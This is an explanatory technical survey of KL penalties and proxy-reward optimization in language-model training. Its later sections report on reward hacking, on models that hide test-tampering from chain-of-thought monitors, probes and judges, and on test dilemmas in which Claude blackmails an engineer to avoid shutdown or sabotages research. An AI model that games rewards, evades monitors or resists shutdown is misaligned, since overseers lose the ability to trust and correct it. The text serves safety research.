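Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are acceptable because their first and last symbols are equal. The model being trained has only the previous symbol as input, so it can't compare the last symbol with the first when it generates the last. At β = 0.2 it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to 000 alone. The starting model, conditioned on the sequence being acceptable, would have given the other six acceptable sequences about 49%.

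Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a model directly toward the conditioned distribution instead. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and the target was the starting model with its wrong proofs removed. They compared divergences ranging from one direction of KL to the other. Training with a divergence close to the one RLHF uses gave the highest success rate on a single try. Training with one closer to the other direction solved more problems when the model had 256 tries, because the model kept more of its rare ways of reaching a proof. Two developers who agree on the target may therefore end up with quite different models if they choose different divergences.

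### Setting a rate

Some behaviors should occur a certain fraction of the time. Khalifa and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women, and they wanted to raise that share to 50%. Without a constraint, rewarding the model for each biography of a woman would push the share toward 100%.

Their method, distributional control, specifies averages over everything the model writes. Let φ(x) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Among all distributions in which φ averages 0.5, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The solution has a familiar form:

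p(x) = π₀(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)) / Z.

To bring the average to exactly 0.5, the odds of a biography being about a woman must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so λ = ln(0.926/0.074) = 2.53. Each biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as likely, each biography of a man about half as likely, and the proportions within each group stay the same. The divergence from the starting model is 0.65 nats.

This is the RLHF optimum for a reward of φ and β = 1/2.53, so a developer who picked that β would aim for the same distribution. Distributional control can handle several rates at once, and it finds the λ for each from samples. It can also combine a rate with a strict requirement, for example that every biography be about a scientist and half of them about women. Korbak argues in his thesis that such goals are hard to express in ordinary reward maximization, which scores one text at a time.

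Khalifa and colleagues then trained the model to approximate p by minimizing KL(p‖π), the opposite direction from RLHF. The share of women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, well short of half. In another run they set four rates for professions:

| Biographies about | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Sports | 20% | 10% | 12% |

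Science, which had been rarest at the start, missed its target by the most. The target was exact in each case, so the shortfall came from the training.

In principle, the same method could bring the toy model's rate to the retrained model's 20%, but the two models' other answers might still differ.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Everything so far treats the reward as given. In practice it is a proxy reward, because a reward model only predicts human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training optimizes such a proxy more strongly.

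Having people judge every version of a model would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They used two methods, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

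The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparison data delayed the decline. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

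Random error in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then each additional point on the proxy brings, on average, half a point of real improvement, so true quality never falls, though heavy-tailed errors can behave differently. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops improving answers.

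The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount ranks answers perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. But the decline has continued to appear since the models of 2022, including in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

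Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that, at any given distance from the starting model, runs with a penalty had the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping it early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far the model could move in each step, which slowed its drift even without a penalty. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance but requires more training steps.

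If the penalty works like early stopping, choosing β is like choosing when to stop SCRUB, and a developer needs some measure of true quality to choose well. The choice of reference matters too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that replacing the reference with the current model every few hundred steps works better than weakening the penalty from the start. The model can then move far from its starting point over many rounds, but in each round the penalty keeps it near a region where the reward model was still reliable.

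## What a KL penalty does not prevent

The penalty in RLHF measures distance from the starting model, so it discourages changes to that model's faults as well as its fluency. Under the formula for the optimum, two answers that earn the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. The version of GPT-2 that wrote about women in only 7.4% of its biographies would keep doing so, at any β, if the reward did not depend on gender. When the reward penalizes a fault, the KL penalty limits how much training can reduce that fault, as in the insult example.

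A developer can look for faults in the starting model by testing it. Errors in the reward are harder to find, and the KL penalty protects against them less than its popularity suggests.

### Large rewards at almost no distance

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely to prevent this when the reward is heavy-tailed. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the starting model's answers have such rewards, then for any number M and any ε > 0, some model has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting model below ε.

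To construct such a model, they pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities among those answers or among the rest. The high-scoring answers then add roughly c or more to the average reward. If the starting model's answers scored above t with probability p, the divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p). When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

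Suppose every reward is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². The average reward is then 2, and one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. Raising that share to 0.1% costs

0.001 · ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.99999999) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

Each of these answers scores at least 10,000, so together they contribute at least 10 to the average. With this particular tail they score 20,000 on average and contribute 20. Higher thresholds make the trade even better:

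| Threshold | New share of answers above it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 2,000 | 0.020 |

If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t), moving 0.1% of answers to above 10,000 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, almost a thousand times as much.

The proxy reward here is the sum of true quality and an error. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, the answers with extreme rewards need not be good. The other 99.9% of answers appear in the same proportions as before, so average reward rises sharply while average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

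With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite, so RLHF has no best model to approach. Training could exploit the tail while staying very close to the starting model, or it could move far from that model and improve true quality on the way. Kwa and colleagues consider the larger move more likely with an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a set value. More extreme exploits then use up more of the allowed divergence, and the model can make room for them by letting its other answers fall back to their original quality.

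### When the errors are better behaved

With light tails, the result can be the opposite. Kwa and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimum's true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero. Independence matters because the weight exp(reward/β) splits into exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β), so the error doesn't interfere with the selection for quality. If both are normally distributed with variance 1, then β = 0.5 raises each average by 2, with a total KL divergence of 4 nats.

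Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes large random errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average but none on the rest. Selecting for a very high reward then picks mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their reward, so quality stops improving. They say it ends up at the average, although the calculation puts it one standard deviation above.

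They tested two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to see which case applies. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that used the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

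This evidence is reassuring but limited, because no search can cover all possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. It also means that heavy tails probably don't explain why true quality fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality, so that answers the proxy overrated also had features people dislike. Heavy tails are a more realistic concern for other rewards, such as a trading agent's profits. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no reason to care about very large losses.

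### A penalty that counts rare changes more heavily

KL divergence is small in the example because it takes the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence instead, which raises that ratio to a power. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(π‖π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ π₀(x) · [π(x)/π₀(x)]^α,

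and it approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. The change that cost 0.0105 nats under KL costs about 4.6 at order 2 and 8.1 at order 3.

The best model under a Rényi limit also looks different. Its probabilities are proportional to

π₀(x) · (r(x) − s)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold s, and zero below it.

At order 2, an answer 20 points above the threshold gets twice the weight of one 10 points above it. Under RLHF with β = 1, it would get e¹⁰ times the weight. The order-2 rule also gives zero probability to every answer below the threshold, whereas ordinary RLHF never reduces an answer's probability to zero.

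Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided that the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not 1/t². With a 1/t² tail the reward's variance is infinite, so under a limit on the divergence of order 2, a model can still raise the average reward indefinitely by spreading small changes over many thresholds. If the order is 3, Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, keeps the average reward below 2.52 · e^(2D/3), where D is the divergence. For D = 0.01 that bound is about 2.54, while the same amount of KL divergence puts no upper limit on the average.

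The experiments deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed by raising each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. A second, stronger reward model stood in for true quality. Its score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. But all the experiments used β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. The higher orders therefore also imposed a stronger penalty, and a larger β might have helped with KL too. The theorem limits only the proxy reward, so it can't guarantee that true quality improves.

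### Staying close to an imitator

The starting model usually learned to imitate people by predicting what they wrote. A developer may hope that a model close to it will also avoid what those people would never do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why closeness doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 cases. KL(person‖imitator) is then −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, which is a close match. If a trained model takes the action in 1% of cases, KL(model‖imitator) is only about 0.014, but KL(model‖person) is infinite because the person's probability is zero. Training an imitator to predict people makes only KL(person‖imitator) small, and that divergence hardly penalizes the imitator for giving a small probability to an action a person never takes.

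More data doesn't solve the problem, even for an ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues consider an imitator that entertains every computable hypothesis about the person's behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is a slightly longer one under which the person behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then maximizes the reward. All data from before the event fit both equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer hypotheses keep at least one part in 2²⁰ of the total weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes its reward therefore incurs a total KL penalty of at most 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats, over its lifetime. With more data, simple events that have never happened become scarcer, but extremely slowly.

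No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight model. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained from Mixtral wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, instead of a KL penalty.

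The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and empty turns were short enough to fit many into a transcript. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted in still more turns. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher's transcripts to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

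A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain if its probability under the starting model is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably farther from real teachers than from Mixtral. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

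The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior while incurring only a small KL penalty, but it doesn't test whether the best ways to earn reward are themselves simple. The silence was simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one hypothesis, the teacher replies in 70% of cases and stays silent in 30%, while under another, she replies in 60% and asks a question in 40%. The imitator replies with probability 60% and gives the other two actions zero probability. With the remaining 40% probability, it asks a person for help. Vyas, Kakade and Barak took the same minimum in their copyright method,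 but they scaled the probabilities up to sum to 1.

A careful choice of the set of plausible hypotheses makes it very likely that the set includes the truth about the person. If it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. KL(model‖person) is then no larger than KL(model‖imitator), so a limit on KL(model‖imitator) also limits KL(model‖person), and the trained model can't take any action that the person never takes.

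Someone has to be available to answer the requests. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others guarantees that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, so requests become rare. The expected number of requests can still grow without limit, for example if the probability falls as 1/√t. Cohen and colleagues also expect the method to hold back a system that could otherwise outperform people. The larger obstacle for now is that they know of no practical way to build such an imitator, and they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

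### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Some developers of reasoning models have stopped using the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer to a math problem and −1 for a wrong one, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from nearly zero. *DAPO* reports how much its other changes contributed, but not the effect of dropping the penalty.

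Other developers keep a small penalty but periodically replace the reference model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA with β = 0.0001. They argue that dropping the penalty suits models with no earlier fine-tuning, but theirs could already reason coherently, so they kept it. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. Whenever progress stalled or test scores fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. When they extended the first run without a reset, its programming scores dropped sharply. The resets often coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of samples, so it is hard to say how much the new reference contributed.

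A third option does without a reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues maximize

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J lists how strongly it responds to each weight, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favors regions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward. The idea is that true quality rarely changes abruptly between similar answers, so a narrow peak in the reward is probably an error. The table shows results for models with 3 billion parameters (instructions) and 1.5 billion (mathematics).

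| Method | Instructions: preferred to a reference answer | Math, answers checked by rule: accuracy | Math, language model as judge: true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 49.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

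The two math columns help explain why use of the KL penalty varies. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty made little difference, although it lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 44%. When a fallible judge scored the answers, the model trained without a penalty learned to get high scores from the judge and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this.

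Gradient regularization did best in all three columns, but the models were small, and the researchers did not tune β for the math experiments. In one instruction-following run with an especially accurate reward model, resets did slightly better. Gradient regularization also does not protect against a reward error that covers a broad, flat region.

### What a moving reference no longer guarantees

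With a fixed reference, training can change the odds between two answers by at most exp(difference in reward/β), however long it runs. Each reset allows the same change again. Ackermann and colleagues show that if every round reaches its optimum, k rounds with penalty β end at the same model as one round with β/k:

π_k(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β).

Suppose the starting model produces an exploit in one answer in a million, the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above everything else, and β is 0.5. Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by e⁴, or about 55. The exploit makes up 0.005% of answers after the first round, 0.3% after the second, 14% after the third and 90% after the fourth. No round moves the model more than 1.5 nats from its current reference, but the final model is 12 nats from the original. After the third round, the exploit is part of the reference, so the penalty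 starts to discourage removing it, as it would any other fault of a starting model.

A developer who resets the reference therefore has to limit the number of rounds or keep measuring the distance from the original model. Resets still worked better than a weaker fixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues explain this by noting that the formula describes only where each round would end, not the path training takes.

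### What closeness does preserve

Staying close to the starting model does help a model keep its earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed example answers. At the same performance on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities.

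They looked for a measurement that would predict this loss. They took a small network that had learned to recognize both digits and clothing, and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so many different solutions were equally good. KL(starting model‖trained model), measured only on the new task, was the best predictor of how much the network forgot about clothing, explaining 96% of the variation. The opposite direction, which RLHF penalizes, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the KL divergence explained 71%.

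When Shenfeld and colleagues chose training labels that kept the solution as close as possible to the starting model, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that closeness to the starting model matters more than the training method. With a reward of 1 or 0, the closest perfect solution is the starting model conditioned on success, which is the same distribution as π_clean. They prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent, but the proof relies on assumptions about the set of available models that real networks may not meet.

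However, their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. The models stayed close to the starting model because they learned from their own answers, to which the starting model already gave fairly high probability. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty directly by training Llama and Qwen models with β = 0.05 and with β = 0. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same either way, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models also forgot much less in supervised training when they generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. A developer who mainly wants to preserve old abilities may therefore get most of the benefit from training on the model's own answers, with or without a penalty.

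## Penalizing a behavior that is measured by a detector

A KL penalty applies to everything a model writes. To remove one particular fault, a developer can instead subtract reward whenever the fault appears. Nobody can read millions of training answers to look for it, so the developer relies on a detector, such as a classifier, a second language model that judges the answers, or a fixed test. Training then lowers the rate at which the detector finds the behavior. Leaving false alarms aside, this is a product of two factors:

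measured rate = rate of the behavior × chance of detecting it.

Suppose a coding assistant cheats on 20% of its tasks and the detector catches 90% of the cheating. The measured rate is then 18%, and training could bring it down to 1.8% in at least three ways.

| | Tasks with cheating | Share detected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Less cheating | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
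| Same cheating, better hidden | 20% | 9% | 1.8% |
| More cheating, hidden better still | 36% | 5% | 1.8% |

Telling these outcomes apart requires a check that doesn't rely on the detector. A careful reader of 100 tasks that the detector did not flag would usually find no cheating in the first outcome, about 19 cases in the second and 35 in the third. Hiding the cheating can also earn a model more reward than stopping, because the model keeps the reward from cheating and avoids the penalty.

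### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to find out whether a model is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the written reasoning.

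*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details of a run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

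Based on these figures, the model mentioned 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80 and didn't mention 46. Unmentioned shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled, while the ones a reader could find in the reasoning fell by only a tenth. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. This calculation is approximate because the features of the solutions are an indirect sign of hacking.

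In a comparable run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had reported an earlier experiment showing that penalizing a model for hacking that showed in its reasoning could fail to stop the hacking while making the reasoning less revealing.

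Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The same technical error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

A matching target could have protected the reasoning in Google's run. The reference would be a model trained in the same way but with its reasoning hidden from the reward, and the comparable run produced nearly such a model. A model that matched it would have kept mentioning its shortcuts, but also kept taking them. Removing the shortcuts would require a reference trained on tasks that offered none.

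### When cheating still pays

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained such a reference. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests for its own code, and trained the reference on the same problems without the loophole. The model wrote no reasoning, so the detectors could use only its answers or its internal activations. Every run included a KL penalty, but all ten runs on the standard problems with the loophole and no detector ended with the model cheating.

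Wong and colleagues then penalized the model whenever a detector flagged an answer. One detector was a probe on the model's activations, and the other was a larger language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in cheating. For comparison, they simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

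The measured rate of cheating is the rate at which the model cheats multiplied by the chance that the detector catches it. If the detector's errors are random, the model can't change that chance, so the measured rate falls only if the model cheats less. But a real detector makes systematic errors, and training can shift the model toward the kinds of cheating it misses.

The incentive to cheat can be calculated. A solution that passes the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiles earned another 0.5. Let s be the model's chance of solving a problem honestly, d the chance that the detector flags cheating, f the chance that it flags an honest attempt, and 3 the penalty. The average rewards are

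cheating: 3.5 − 3d

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

Honesty earns more reward than cheating if d − f is greater than 1 − s. The model solved about 35% of the problems at the point where cheating usually took over, so d − f had to exceed 0.65. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, cheating earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25, which are the values that Wong and colleagues report. If the model learns to avoid detection and d falls to 0.7, cheating earns 1.4, which is more than an honest attempt earns, even though the detector still catches most cheating.

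Easier problems should also help, according to the formula, because a higher s lowers the gap that the detector needs. The model could solve 20% of the standard problems at the start, and Wong and colleagues raised that share to 49% by replacing some of them with easier ones. Without any detector, 60% of the runs then ended in cheating instead of all of them, and the cheating began about 70 steps later. The formula can't explain this improvement, since cheating always earns more when nothing penalizes it. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent honest successes give the model more reason to keep solving problems honestly before it discovers the loophole.

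*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) extends the incentive argument to AI agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some of it when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average than following it, training favors agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. Further training can then reduce safety by making the agent better at evading the monitor. This analysis of incentives doesn't establish how often real agents learn to reason this way, but the programming experiments are consistent with it.

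### Stronger penalties and second detectors

With the probe, the model first cheated in ways that the probe already misjudged. Its internal activations shifted only later, making the probe less accurate. With the judge, the model disguised its cheating more often. It added explanatory text after the code in 29% of cheating answers, compared with 5% without a detector.

A developer may not notice this by checking the trained model with a different judge. When the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges dropped by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them, so their readings are not independent evidence that the cheating has stopped. More capable judges stayed more accurate during training, even though all the judges had scored about the same on a test beforehand.

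Larger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating, but with the probe they also led to more evasion. In 40% of the runs with the heaviest penalties, the model degenerated. It gave only wrong answers, and its activations moved away from what the probe could detect. Much as with gradient ascent on text, the measured rate of cheating did not indicate whether the model was still useful.

Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training without penalizing them. Shifting activations then no longer reduced the probe's accuracy, but the model still learned to cheat in the ways that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged answers resembles the conditioning that produces π_clean, except that it uses the detector's labels instead of the true ones, so undetected cheating stays in training and can still earn reward.

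In two other tasks, the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging, used easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or dropped flagged answers. In the first task, giving medical advice, the reward was 1 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, which encouraged flattery. The combined measures reduced flattery to the rate of the model trained without this loophole. In the second task, writing biographies, these measures stopped the model from inventing facts when the detector was a judge but helped little when it was a probe.

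The reference model is important in the medical task because the model already flattered some patients before training, so a rate of zero would be a stricter target than undoing the effect of the loophole. But a developer who knows the loophole well enough to build this reference can close the loophole and release the resulting model. If the loophole is unknown, the developer can't build the reference and may have only a detector.

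### Removing what the detector dislikes

A detector also flags harmless text. With b as the rate of the behavior and d and f as before,

measured rate = b · d + (1 − b) · f.

Training can therefore lower the measured rate in a third way, by avoiding harmless text that the detector mistakes for the behavior. This matters more as the behavior becomes rarer. Suppose a detector flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, about 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If only 0.5% is toxic, that share is about 18%, and any further reduction in the measured rate comes mostly from removing harmless text.

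Early work on insults and hate speech in language models ran into this problem. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier for online comments. They had a 1.4-billion-parameter model continue each prompt 25 times and measured how often at least one continuation scored as toxic. They reduced this rate by filtering the training data, filtering the model's outputs with a second classifier, or both.

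| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 87% |
| Trained on the 22% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores | 17% | 41% |
| Standard, with filtered outputs | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the behavior itself had become rarer. But after the strongest interventions, the raters often disagreed with the classifier about texts it still scored as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that the models had also become worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about marginalized groups or in their dialects.

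*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) attributes this problem to the classifiers' training data, where African American English and mentions of minority identities appear disproportionately often in texts labeled toxic. Steering a model away from high toxicity scores therefore also steers it away from that dialect and those identities. Detoxification made the models worse at continuing text in African American English, and stronger detoxification made them worse still.

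Matching a model trained on filtered data would not have solved this. Welbl and colleagues had trained such models, but they had used Perspective API to choose the documents, so the classifier's mistakes affected these models too. The models also still produced a lot of toxic text, and filtering the standard model's outputs gave lower toxicity scores than even the strictest filtering of its training data. A better reference would exclude toxic text without changing the share of text about each group. Distributional control, the method that raised the share of biographies about women, could express such a target, but someone would still have to recognize toxic text in every dialect.

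For a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests, the corresponding side effect is needless refusals. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a chatbot has learned to refuse exactly what the detector above would flag. It would refuse about 22 harmless requests for every dangerous one. A test that counts only answers to dangerous requests does not measure needless refusals. For harmless requests, the obvious reference is the chatbot before it learned to refuse, just as RMU uses the original model as its reference for ordinary text. The developer still needs a correct label for each training request, which the detector did not reliably provide.

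### Training on cases like the test

A test of a model's behavior is also a detector, and it covers only the situations its designers thought of. One such test puts Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in these dilemmas.

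The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers that avoided the misconduct. They then had the model that wrote the answers think about its values, which made the answers more likely to explain why the misconduct would be wrong. In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
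|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas lowered the test score without reducing misconduct in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Training on the advice data worked as well on the test with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on the similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those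 dilemmas.

The advice data are less like the test, so a good score after training on them is better evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer to better match its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

Claude before this training would have been the wrong reference, because staying close to it would have preserved the tendency behind its misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct came largely from the original training on human text. When the later safety training did not cover a situation, the model treated it as the start of a dramatic story and acted as fictional AIs often do. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which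 AIs behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

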